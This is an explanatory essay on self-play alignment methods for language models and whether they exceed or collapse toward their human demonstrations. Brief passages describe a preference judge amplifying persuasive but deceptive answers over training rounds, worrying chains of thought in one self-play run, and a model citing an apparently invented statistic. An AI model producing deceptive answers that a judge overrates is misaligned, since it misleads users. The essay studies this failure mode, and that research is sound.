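# Can Self-Play Alignment Exceed Its Human Demonstrations, or Does It Collapse Toward Them?

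## What self-play alignment is and what it would mean to exceed the demonstrations

Self-play alignment is a family of methods for training language models in which a model's own earlier outputs serve as the opponent, as negative examples or as training data. Alignment here means the stage of training that turns a model that only continues text into one that answers requests the way people want. This stage usually relies on people to write example answers or choose the better of two answers. Self-play adds to a limited supply of such data by having the model generate more. The idea comes from game-playing programs, such as TD-Gammon for backgammon and AlphaGo Zero for Go, that became strong by playing against copies of themselves.

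A self-play method for language models needs a source of judgments about which output is better, because no rule decides between two letters of condolence the way the rules of backgammon decide who won. The choice of source strongly affects how good the model can become and how varied its outputs remain.

### Policies, demonstrations and preferences

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), then does the same for each token that follows. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a complete response gives the probability of that response. The resulting distribution over responses is the model's *policy*. Asking the model the same question a hundred times samples a range of answers from this distribution. Average quality and variety are properties of the distribution, and a single answer reveals little about either.

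Alignment usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects *demonstrations*, which are example responses to sample prompts, and trains the model to make those responses more probable. Training minimises the average of $-\log \pi(y|x)$, where $\pi$ is the policy (the model being trained), $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is its demonstration. This average is lowest when the policy exactly matches the distribution of the demonstrations, including their faults. If 30% of the demonstrations are vague, a policy that matches them exactly will give vague responses 30% of the time.

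Preference data works differently. A person sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. To turn many such picks into something a model can train on, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each response a score $r$ and relates scores to the chance of winning:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

A's chance of beating B depends only on the gap between their scores. If A scores 1 higher, it wins about 73% of comparisons, and if it scores 2 higher, it wins about 88%. Developers train a network called a *reward model* to produce scores that make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. Giving each response a single score puts the responses in order, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. Human preferences sometimes run in loops instead, so *Self-Play Preference Optimization for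 Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) drops the scores and works with the win probabilities directly.

A model that chases reward alone tends to drift toward whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore tie it to a *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and charge it for moving away. The charge is the *KL penalty*, after Kullback–Leibler divergence: draw responses from the new policy, take the logarithm of how much more probable each one is than under the reference, and average. Training then maximises the average reward minus $1/\eta$ times this divergence, where a larger $\eta$ means a looser tie. The best policy under that trade-off has a simple form:

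$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\eta\, r(y)}$$

Each response's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose the reference policy gives a terse answer 90% of the time and a fuller one 10% of the time, and the fuller answer scores one point higher. With $\eta = 2$, the fuller answer rises from 10% to about 45%. An answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward. Real models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but a sufficiently improbable answer may never be sampled in training, and so never be rewarded.

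### Where the winning signal comes from

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, a method that always treats the demonstration as better than the model's own answer. It starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. The model answers prompts from the demonstration set, 50,000 of them in the first round of the main experiment, and each answer is paired with the demonstration for the same prompt. Training then raises the probability of the demonstration and lowers that of the model's answer, both measured relative to the previous version of the model. The updated model answers the prompts again, and its new answers are the rejected ones in the next round.

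One of their examples asks how commuters travel in Southampton. The demonstration contains a disclaimer about current data and names buses as the historical favourite. The starting model instead gave exact percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking, which look invented. After one round of training, its answer included a disclaimer about up-to-date statistics and described the options in general terms. The demonstration was the better answer here, but the procedure doesn't check which answer is better. If the model's answer had been better, training would still have made it less likely.

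A method can instead have the model write both responses in the pair and let a judge choose between them. In the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, and a judge compares them to estimate each response's win rate against the model's own output. Training raises a response's probability if its win rate is above half, lowers it if the rate is below half, and leaves it unchanged at exactly half. The next round repeats this with the updated model. Their experiments used 60,000 prompts without responses, and the judge was PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. Demonstrations therefore influence training only through the starting model. The algorithm aims for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, and *RSPO* (2025) describes most existing self-play alignment methods as having the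 same aim.

The judge can also be the model being trained. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) began with 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. In each round, the model wrote four candidate answers to each new prompt and graded each candidate out of five against a written rubric, averaging three grades per candidate. The highest- and lowest-graded candidates formed a winner–loser pair. The model trained on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. The resulting model then wrote and graded the next batch. Yuan and colleagues hoped that the model's grading would improve along with its writing, raising the standard for later rounds.

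*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simpler version with no rubric, where the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. Putting that reward into the KL formula above raises every probability to the power $1 + \eta$ and rescales. Common answers become more common and rare ones rarer, with no new information from outside. This is called *sharpening*, and it helps only if the model's most probable answers were already its good ones.

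The remaining source is a checker outside the model, whose rules don't have to be learned from preferences. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. The model plays both sides, and the rules determine which side wins or whether the game is a draw. Training then makes the winning side's moves more probable and the losing side's less probable, after adjusting for any advantage a side has from its position, such as moving first. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Python interpreter. In one type of task, the model proposes a short program and an input, the interpreter runs the program and records the output, and the model then tries to predict that output. The model earns a reward for a correct prediction and also for proposing a task of suitable difficulty. A task it solves on a quarter of its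 attempts earns 0.75, while a task it always or never solves earns nothing.

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) describes a theorem-proving system in which the checker is proof-verification software. The model acts as both a conjecturer, which proposes mathematical statements, many of them variants of known results, and a prover, which tries to prove them. Proofs that pass the check become training data for the prover, and statements that the prover could only just prove become training data for the conjecturer, so the problems get harder as the prover improves.

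*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) allows verifiers, reward models and even teacher models to take part, as long as the loop runs without continuing human annotation. By that test, all these methods count as self-play, including the last group, which relies heavily on an outside tool. They differ a great deal in what they can align, however. An interpreter can confirm a program's output, but no such tool can check whether a reply is tactful. For most of what people ask of an assistant, methods must rely on demonstrations, a preference judge or the model's own opinion.

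### What counts as exceeding

A claim that a model exceeds its demonstrations can mean that it scores higher than the average demonstrator, or higher than the best one, which is much harder. It can also mean that the model does something no demonstration shows. This is a claim about new abilities, and it does not follow from a higher average score.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give the comparison with the best demonstrator a formal definition. Let $f_1, \dots, f_k$ be the experts who produced the data and $R(f)$ the average reward of an expert's responses on some set of test prompts. A model $\hat f$ *transcends* its experts if

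$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

They then show that a perfect imitator cannot outperform the best expert when all the experts answer the same kinds of prompt in equal numbers. The imitator's policy is then the plain average of the experts' policies, so its reward is the plain average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's reward.

The assumption about equal numbers matters more than it seems to. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relaxes it. Imagine a lawyer and a cryptographer, each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's. On a test split evenly between the fields, both score 50%. If each writes demonstrations only about their own field, a faithful imitator of the pooled data scores 90%, which is better than either person but no better than the demonstrations. Abreu and colleagues prove for two experts that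 this requires the expert who is better on a given question to also tend to be the one who wrote about it. So even if self-play settles at the level of the demonstrations, the model is not necessarily limited to the level of one person.

Sampling at a low temperature is another way a model can exceed its best demonstrator without self-play. Temperature is a setting that controls how responses are drawn from a model. At 1 the model follows its policy as trained, and near 0 it almost always gives its most probable response. Zhang and colleagues trained small models to imitate online chess games. At a temperature of 0.001, a model trained on players rated no higher than 1,000 played at about 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,300 reached about the same level, but one trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to majority voting.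 Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position is often better than the move any one of them would have played.

Abreu and colleagues found the same effect with invented facts and simulated experts. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on 100 of them answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The improvement depends on the errors being independent, because if most of the experts share a misconception, the majority answer is wrong.

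Neither voting nor specialisation produces an answer that was missing from the data. Abreu and colleagues test whether a model can do so by asking it two-step questions. For example, one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born, but no expert knows both facts and no training text links the company to the birthplace. A model that answers correctly has combined facts from separate sources. Demonstrations can prepare a model for such questions, but they cannot confirm its answers. An outside checker has an advantage here, because proof-verification software, for instance, can accept a proof of a statement that nobody had written down before.

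### What counts as collapse

People use "collapse" for two different outcomes. In the first, training moves the policy to the demonstrations and stops there, so the model gets no better. In the second, the policy becomes narrower than the demonstrations, and some kinds of answer that people wrote become rarer or disappear. *Model collapse*, a term from research on repeated training with model-made data, refers to this narrowing followed by a loss of quality. The two outcomes can't both be true of the same policy, because a policy that matches the demonstrations exactly keeps all their variety.

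On the other hand, a model can easily exceed its demonstrations and narrow at the same time. In an invented example, people have written four types of answer to a request for medical advice, and a judge scores each type out of ten. One round of training follows the KL formula with $\eta = 1$.

| Type of answer | Judge's score | Share of demonstrations | Share after one round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
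| Plain and sound | 7 | 60% | 85.9% |
| Vague | 4 | 30% | 2.1% |
| Sound, in a minority dialect | 6 | 8% | 4.2% |
| Persuasive but deceptive | 8 | 2% | 7.8% |
| *Average score* | | *6.04* | *6.97* |
| *Effective number of types* | | *2.6* | *1.7* |

The average score rises by almost a full point, so the policy now beats the average demonstrator. Its answers also become less diverse. The effective number of types, a standard diversity count that would equal four if all four types were equally common, falls by a third. Whether the policy beats the *best* demonstrator depends on who wrote what. If every contributor wrote the same mixture, they all average 6.04 and the policy beats them all. But it would fall just short of a contributor who wrote only plain, sound answers, since that person would average 7. Every type of answer the policy produces was already in the demonstrations.

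This happened with the chess models, which got stronger by becoming narrower. At a temperature of 0.001, a model plays nearly the same move every time in a given position, whereas the humans it learned from played many. A perfect checker doesn't remove the problem either. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) describe two hypothetical theorem provers that can each prove six theorems. One prover's theorems are all in a single cluster of related results, while the other's are spread over two clusters, which puts more unproved theorems within reach. Counting proofs would not distinguish the two provers. Chen and Li took up the issue because existing self-play provers tend to generate artificially complicated statements rather than the deeper ones a mathematician would want.

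### Rare behaviour, wanted and unwanted

The shares in the table's two smallest rows change in opposite directions, and both changes are bad. The dialect answers are sound, and for some readers they are the clearest available, but the judge scores them slightly lower and their share halves. The same could happen to a well-argued dissenting view on a contested question, which may lose most comparisons because most people disagree with it. The deceptive answers start out even rarer, but the judge scores them well and their share nearly quadruples.

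If each round's policy becomes the next round's reference and the judge's scores stay fixed, then after four rounds deceptive answers make up 64% of the total and dialect answers less than 0.1%. The judge's average score has risen to 7.6. A more careful reader might give dialect answers the same 7 as plain ones and deceptive answers 0, and by those scores the average would fall from 6.0 to 2.5.

So self-play should not simply preserve all rare behaviour or remove all of it. Exact matching would keep the dialect at 8% and the deception at 2% indefinitely. Sharpening on the model's own probabilities would reduce both, which is desirable for the deception but not for the dialect. A judge amplifies whichever rare behaviours it overrates. Ideally, the training signal would distinguish rare behaviours worth keeping from those worth removing, which is impossible from rarity alone.

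There is little reported evidence of rare harmful behaviour in self-play training. Zhao and colleagues noticed that one of their models, built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, occasionally produced worrying chains of thought, which they called the "uh-oh moment". The interpreter that supplied the rewards checked the answers to coding tasks and did not assess whether the reasoning was sinister. But "occasionally" does not specify a rate, and the observation does not show whether self-play made such thoughts more common or merely failed to remove them.

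### The question in 2024

This form of the question dates to the closing remarks of the SPIN paper. Chen and colleagues had proved that their training stops changing the model only when its policy equals the distribution of the demonstrations. They concluded that a fixed target generated by humans "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance" of the model. In the same year, Yuan and colleagues similarly suggested that reward models trained on human preferences may not exceed human performance. In 2026, Yang and colleagues were still asking whether models whose supervision always comes from humans can surpass human-level performance.

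The theorem's ceiling is a whole distribution of responses, and as the lawyer and the cryptographer show, a pooled distribution can be well above the level of any one contributor. The demonstrations in the SPIN experiments were also not strictly human. They came from UltraChat, a collection of about 1.4 million dialogues that its makers generated with OpenAI's Turbo models, so training would have stopped improving the model at the level of another company's chatbot. To get past the ceiling, perhaps to superhuman performance, Chen and colleagues proposed a target distribution that changes during training, but they did not specify what should change it.

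## Theory: self-play that imitates demonstrations

Self-play that imitates demonstrations is the easiest kind to analyse because its target is fixed. Chen and colleagues proved that SPIN stops changing the model once its distribution matches that of the demonstrations. This doesn't show that training reaches that point, because the updates could push a model that is slightly off even further away. Whether they lead to the demonstrations depends on how strongly SPIN ties each round's model to the previous one. At the strength Chen and colleagues used for most of their training, exact updates would move the model further from the demonstrations every round.

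### From two players to one model

The derivation begins with two players. A discriminator tries to tell demonstrations from model outputs by giving each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $f(x,y)$. An opponent writes responses and tries to score highly. Let $\pi_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution of the demonstrations and $\pi_t$ the policy at the start of round $t$. The discriminator sees a demonstration $y$ from $\pi_{\text{data}}$ and a model output $y'$ from $\pi_t$, and it minimises

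$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the gap between the two scores grows. Chen and colleagues use the logistic loss, $\ell(s) = \log(1 + e^{-s})$. A straight-line loss would reward ever larger gaps, so the scores could grow without limit. The logistic loss flattens out once the gap is large.

The opponent then looks for a policy whose responses score highly, and pays a KL penalty with weight $\lambda$ for moving away from $\pi_t$:

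$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[f(x,y)] - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

This is the trade-off between reward and KL penalty from the previous section, with $f$ as the reward, $\pi_t$ as the reference policy and $\lambda = 1/\eta$. The solution therefore has the same form, $\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)\, e^{f(x,y)/\lambda}$.

So far the method needs two networks. Chen and colleagues remove one by reading the solution backwards. If $\pi$ is the best reply to $f$, then $f$ must equal $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_t)$, apart from a constant for each prompt. So they restrict the discriminator to scores of exactly that form. Training the discriminator now means adjusting a language model $\pi$, and the opponent's best reply to the finished discriminator is that same $\pi$. One model plays both roles, and the loss becomes

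$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\right)\right]$$

Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and a few training steps double the probability of a demonstration and halve the probability of the model's own answer. The quantity inside $\ell$ rises from 0 to 0.14, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. Both log ratios measure change since the round began, so the loss can fall even if the demonstration remains much less probable than the model's answer.

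### Where training comes to rest

Theorem 5.2 in the SPIN paper assumes that $\ell$ is decreasing and convex, with a negative slope at zero, and that the network can represent $\pi_{\text{data}}$ exactly. If $\pi_t$ already equals $\pi_{\text{data}}$, then leaving the model unchanged minimizes the loss for every value of $\lambda$. If $\pi_t$ differs from $\pi_{\text{data}}$, then for some value of $\lambda$ another policy has a lower loss than $\pi_t$, so training with that value changes the model.

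The first half follows from symmetry. When the two distributions match, $y$ and $y'$ are interchangeable, so any change to the policy that lowers the loss on one pair raises it on an equally likely pair with the responses swapped. Because $\ell$ is convex, the increase is at least as large as the decrease. For the second half, Chen and colleagues compare the current policy with $\pi_{\text{data}}$. When $\lambda$ is small, switching to $\pi_{\text{data}}$ changes the loss by roughly $\lambda\,\ell'(0)$ times the sum of the two KL divergences between the policies, one in each direction. That sum is positive whenever the policies differ, and $\ell'(0)$ is negative, so the loss falls.

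The words "for some value of $\lambda$" leave a loophole, because a developer who picked a different value might in principle get stuck elsewhere. Theorem 5.4 closes it for the logistic loss. With that loss, the best possible score for a response is $\log(\pi_{\text{data}}/\pi_t)$ plus a constant, which is large for responses that demonstrators give more often than the model does. Setting this equal to $\lambda \log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ gives the next policy:

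$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

The result assumes that training finds the exact minimum and that the network can represent it. Under these assumptions, training raises the probability of responses that the model gives less often than the demonstrations do, and lowers the probability of those it gives more often. If $\pi_t$ gives every response a nonzero probability, $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the only policy that training leaves unchanged.

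Suppose demonstrators give one answer to a prompt 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, but the supervised fine-tuned model gives them 90% and 10% of the time. With $\lambda = 2$, SPIN moves the model's shares to about 82% and 18% after one round, 77% and 23% after two, and 73% and 27% after three, which brings the second answer close to the demonstrators' 30%. In theory, then, SPIN does not narrow the model, whereas sharpening would have pushed the second answer below 10%.

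### How the penalty weight decides convergence

The same formula shows how fast the model approaches the demonstrations, and whether it does. Write the error on a response as $e_t(y) = \log(\pi_t(y|x)/\pi_{\text{data}}(y|x))$. Taking logarithms of the update gives

$$e_{t+1}(y) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right) e_t(y) + \text{constant}$$

where the constant is the same for every response to the prompt and only keeps the probabilities summing to one. Each round therefore multiplies the difference between any two responses' errors by $1 - 1/\lambda$. The errors die away only if this factor lies between $-1$ and 1, which means that $\lambda$ must exceed one half. The table follows the majority answer, whose correct share is 70%, through three exact rounds.

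| $\lambda$ | Error factor per round | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.8 | 90% | 87% | 85% | 82% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 90% | 82% | 77% | 73% |
| 1 | 0 | 90% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 90% | 38% | 90% | 38% |
| 0.25 | −3 | 90% | 4% | 99.9998% | almost 0% |

At $\lambda = 1$ the model matches the demonstrations after one round. Between 0.5 and 1 it overshoots them, but by less each round. At 0.25 the demonstrations are still a fixed point, but an unstable one. Each round overshoots by three times the error it was meant to correct, so the policy swings between the two answers until one of them has almost no probability.

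Chen and colleagues report in their appendix that they used a value of 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5.0 for the fourth. At 0.1 the factor is $-9$, so one exact round would cut the probability of the majority answer in the example from 90% to about 1 in 80,000.

Nothing like this shows up in their results, because their training stopped well short of the minimum. They made two passes over the data in each round, with a peak learning rate of 0.0000005 that they later cut to a fifth of that. At the first step of a round, $\pi$ equals $\pi_t$, so all the log ratios are zero and every pair carries the same weight. The gradient terms from the model's own answers average to zero because probabilities sum to one, which leaves the gradient of ordinary supervised fine-tuning multiplied by $\lambda/2$. In expectation, each round of SPIN therefore starts in the direction of plain imitation, and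 overshooting is a danger only much later in the round.

Incomplete training thus keeps the algorithm from the result its formula predicts, but the formula's guarantee no longer applies. The demonstration distribution is still a fixed point, since the expected update is zero once the model matches it. How close the model gets now depends on the learning rate and the stopping time, which neither theorem covers. After the first round, Chen and colleagues also departed from the theory by adding the previous round's model answers to the new ones, so half of the losing responses came from an older model than the theorem assumes.

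### Self-play as adversarial imitation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, place SPIN within an older family of methods called adversarial imitation learning, which researchers have applied to robotics among other things. One player looks for a reward that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the other changes the learner's behaviour to earn that reward. For language models, Li and colleagues write the game as

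$$\max_r \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{data}}}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)]\big) - \psi(r)\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\sigma$ is a link function that never decreases as the gap between the two averages grows, and $\psi$ is a penalty that limits the reward. The choice of $\sigma$ and $\psi$ determines which distance between the model and the demonstrations the game minimises.

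| Method | Link function | Limit on the reward | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPIN with a linear loss | Identity, $\sigma(s) = s$ | A maximum, which SPIN doesn't enforce | Total variation |
| SPIN with the logistic loss | $-\log(1+e^{-s})$ | A maximum, which SPIN doesn't enforce | KL divergence |
| SPIF, the method of Li and colleagues | Identity | A penalty on the squared reward | Mixed $\chi^2$ divergence |

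Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The mixed $\chi^2$ divergence adds up the squared differences, each divided by the sum of the two probabilities. Preference-based self-play fits the same scheme, with a judge replacing the demonstrator.

When the network can match the demonstrations exactly, all of these distances reach zero at the same policy, and the choice between them affects only how training gets there. The choice matters much more when an exact match is impossible. Suppose a small network drops a type of response that makes up 2% of the demonstrations and spreads that 2% over the rest. Total variation rises to 2% of its maximum and the mixed $\chi^2$ divergence to about 1%, so either method would barely penalize the omission. The KL divergence from the demonstrations to the model, by contrast, would be infinite.

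No theorem guarantees that a SPIN model with limited capacity will keep rare responses, even though SPIN appears in the KL row. Li and colleagues justify that entry with a lemma about exact logistic updates. It shows that the KL divergence falls to at most $1 - 1/\lambda$ of its previous value each round when $\lambda$ is greater than 1, and vanishes in one round when $\lambda$ equals 1. The lemma assumes that the network can represent each new policy, so it doesn't apply to a network that can't. In the proof of Theorem 5.4, Chen and colleagues find that the best discriminator's loss depends on a Jensen–Shannon divergence, another bounded distance, so that result doesn't provide the guarantee either.

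### A bounded reward and a convergence theorem

Li and colleagues designed SPIF to deal with demonstrations that are no better than the model's own answer, or partly worse. SPIN still treats such pairs as wins for the demonstration, and its implicit reward, $\log(\pi_{\text{data}}/\pi_t)$ at the optimum, has no upper limit. With a penalty of strength $c$ on the squared reward, the best reward is instead

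$$r^*(x,y) = \frac{1}{c} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y|x) - \pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y|x) + \pi(y|x)}$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, SPIN's gradients started at a size of around $10^4$ and collapsed to about $10^{-4}$, while SPIF's mostly stayed between 10 and 100.

Bounding the reward limits the damage that a bad demonstration can do, but it also slows the return of a good response that the model has nearly lost. For example, if a response makes up 30% of the demonstrations but the model gives it once in a million tries, SPIN's ideal reward for it is 12.6, and SPIF's, with $c = 1$, is just under 1. With a KL weight of 1, SPIN multiplies the response's probability by 300,000, which restores it to 30% in one round. SPIF multiplies it by at most 2.7 before rescaling.

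The central theorem of Li and colleagues concerns an algorithm in which the two players take turns. Each round, the reward player improves its reward without straying too far from the previous one, and the policy player improves its policy under a KL penalty. Let $J(\pi, r)$ be the average reward of the demonstrations minus that of the policy. After $K$ rounds, let $\bar\pi$ be the average of all the policies so far and $\bar r$ the average reward function. The theorem bounds the *duality gap*:

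$$\max_r J(\bar\pi, r) - \min_\pi J(\pi, \bar r) \;\le\; \mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(D+B)\,R_{\max}^2}{\sqrt K}\right)$$

The gap is the total the two players could gain by switching from their average play to a best reply. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward allowed, $D$ is the largest KL divergence from the demonstrations to any policy the network can represent, and $B$ is a similar quantity for rewards. If the reward player can use any reward within the limit, the gap is at least $2R_{\max}$ times the total variation between $\bar\pi$ and the demonstrations. So as the gap shrinks, the average policy approaches the demonstrations, but slowly, because a bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

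Li and colleagues assume *realizability*, meaning that the network can represent the theorem's target policy and reward. This assumption is doubtful when a model with a few billion parameters imitates the output of a stronger chatbot, as in the UltraChat experiments. The theorem also requires the identity link function, so it does not apply to the logistic version of SPIN that Chen and colleagues trained.

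Also, the guarantee is for the *average iterate*, the mixture of all the policies from training, whereas developers deploy the *last iterate*, the final policy. The two can behave very differently. When $\lambda = 0.5$ in the earlier table, the majority answer's share alternates between 90% and 38% forever. The average of those two policies gives it 64%, which is closer to the correct 70% than either one. A developer could deploy the average by storing the model from every round and choosing one at random for each request, but Li and colleagues note that practical work evaluates the last model.

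Their own lemma about logistic updates gives a stronger result, that the last iterate converges for exact updates with $\lambda \geq 1$. The error formula above extends this to any $\lambda > 1/2$, at least when the number of possible responses is finite. So the worry about averages applies to the identity-link methods, including SPIF, while everything anyone has run is subject to the worry about inexact updates.

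Theory and practice are far apart in the SPIF experiments. Li and colleagues set $c = 2$, which keeps the ideal reward within ±0.5, and use a KL weight of 0.001. The duality gap can't exceed 2 with rewards in that range, but one term in their proof, $R_{\max}^2$ divided by twice the KL weight, equals 125, so the bound excludes no possible value of the gap in these runs. The loss also pulls the scaled log ratio of each demonstration towards 0.5, and reaching that target would require multiplying the demonstration's probability by $e^{500}$. As with SPIN, the model stays close to where it started because training stops early.

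### Two attempts to steady SPIN

*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that SPIN becomes unstable as the model's answers approach the demonstrations. When an answer is identical to the demonstration, the two log ratios cancel, so the loss is constant and every policy minimises it. This is true for a pair of identical texts, but two distributions can match while individual draws from them differ. In that case the logistic loss still has a single minimum at the unchanged model, and only a linear loss would be completely flat. A weaker version of the concern does hold, because near the target the expected gradient approaches zero while the noise from a finite set of pairs remains, so further training mostly fits that noise.

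SPACE scores each response separately. The model estimates the probability that a response is a demonstration, and training improves that estimate. With equal numbers of demonstrations and generated responses, the estimate is $\pi/(\pi + \pi_t)$. This is noise contrastive estimation, a standard technique for learning a distribution by distinguishing its samples from noise. Wang and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest loss is $\pi_{\text{data}}$, and that a model that reaches it stays there. An exact version of SPACE would reach $\pi_{\text{data}}$ in a single round, as SPIN does at $\lambda = 1$. It takes several rounds in practice only because the data are limited and the optimisation is incomplete.

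Scoring the two responses separately also fixes a flaw in SPIN's loss, which depends only on the difference between two log ratios. That loss can fall while the demonstration becomes *less* probable, as long as the probability of the model's own answer falls by a larger factor. When both responses become less probable, other texts become more probable, and these may be worse than either response. Wang and colleagues observed demonstrations becoming less probable in the first round of SPIN and more probable under SPACE. Overshooting at a small $\lambda$ could also produce the decline seen with SPIN, and the measurement doesn't distinguish the two causes.

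*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces T-SPIN, which adds a third response to each pair, written by the model as it was before any self-play. The loss also favours the current model's answers over these original ones, which still provides a training signal when the signal from the comparison with the demonstrations fades. T-SPIN also drops the previous model from the score, so a response's score is a constant $\alpha$ times its log probability. Wang and colleagues made this change because a higher reward in SPIN often came with a lower probability, as it did for nearly half the samples in one round.

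That disagreement isn't necessarily a fault. If 30% of the demonstrations take a minority form, a demonstration of that form *should* stay less probable than the majority answer, even after its share has grown. Removing the previous model from the score also removes the property that Chen and colleagues proved. In the first round, before the third response plays any part, the logistic argument gives

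$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If the model already matches the demonstrations, the ratio is 1 for every response, and the policy that exactly minimizes the objective gives all responses equal probability. A correct 70/30 split between two responses would become 50/50, and a policy that gave every possible string of text equal probability would produce gibberish. T-SPIN doesn't do this in practice, and its average benchmark scores rose in every round, but early stopping must be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues' theorem describes the gradient and doesn't establish where training converges.

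### How firm is the ceiling?

Chen and colleagues described the demonstrations as a ceiling on performance, but their update formula moves the model toward the demonstrations whether it starts out worse or better than them. In the two-answer prompt, if the first answer is correct and the second is wrong, the demonstrators are right 70% of the time and the model 90%. With $\lambda = 2$, three exact rounds reduce the model's accuracy to 73%. The arithmetic is the same as before, when it seemed to help a neglected minority. The formula has no term for quality, so it restores under-represented errors just as it restores under-represented dialects. A bounded reward like SPIF's weakens the pull but doesn't change its direction.

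The ceiling applies to responses sampled at temperature 1. A model sampled at a low temperature can still outperform the demonstrators, as the chess models did, but that gain isn't due to self-play, since perfect supervised fine-tuning would allow it too.

The theorems also assume that training has access to $\pi_{\text{data}}$. In the SPIN experiments, each prompt came with only one demonstration, so a 70/30 split of opinion looks the same as unanimity in the data for a single prompt. Fully minimising the loss on this finite sample would favour the recorded answer to each prompt and suppress the alternatives, including those that 30% of demonstrators would have written. A model can learn the true spread only by generalising across similar prompts, some of which have the minority answer. Neural networks do this to some extent, but the theorems don't establish how well, and the rarest behaviours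 have the fewest neighbouring examples to learn from.

$\lambda$ also determines what happens to a response that the model never gives. When $\lambda$ is greater than 1, the update is a weighted geometric mean of the old policy and the demonstrations, so a response with zero probability under the old policy stays at zero however often people write it. But a response with even a tiny probability can become common. With $\lambda = 2$, a response that starts at one in a million and makes up 30% of the demonstrations rises to 0.07%, 1.6%, 8% and 16% over four rounds. The demonstrations supply the response, so the model doesn't have to sample it first, which is an advantage over methods that can only reward what the model samples.

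Under the formula, a response that demonstrators would never write gets zero probability after a single exact round, at any $\lambda$. This rules out both deception that no demonstration contains and answers better than anyone has written. Exact SPIN therefore can't exceed its demonstrations in the strict sense of producing something missing from the data. In real training, a novel answer may survive because the model never produced it as a losing response, or because the run ended too soon to remove it.

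Experiments give the ceiling only indirect support. Chen and colleagues found that the gain in average benchmark score shrank to 0.19 points by the fourth round, which they took as a sign that the model had reached a limit. But they had cut the learning rate to a fifth of its previous value in the third round and raised $\lambda$ fifty-fold in the fourth, and smaller steps produce smaller gains even when a model is far from its limit. Li and colleagues offer better evidence, since they kept SPIF's settings fixed for six rounds and Qwen3-4B's scores still leveled off after the third. Even so, those scores come from exam-style questions on science and common sense, while the demonstrations are chat responses, so a plateau in the scores doesn't mean that the model's chat responses match the demonstrations.

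One of the sample answers that Chen and colleagues print suggests that a model trained with SPIN may pick up a demonstration's disclaimer without the restraint that goes with it. The prompt asks how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of nearby towns. The demonstration includes a disclaimer about having no recent data and refers the reader to official statistics. After three rounds of SPIN, the model's answer opens with a similar disclaimer but then cites a 2019 report for a projected growth rate of 2.3% a year.

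Li and colleagues conclude from their framework that existing self-play algorithms for language models cannot achieve unlimited gains through iteration alone. This follows for the methods they analyse, which imitate either a fixed set of demonstrations or the verdicts of a fixed judge, but it doesn't extend to self-play with an outside checker, such as proof-verification software. Self-play with a preference judge is an intermediate case. Its limit is the policy that the judge's preferences imply, and this policy can be better than the demonstrations if the judge recognises good answers more reliably than the demonstrators wrote them.

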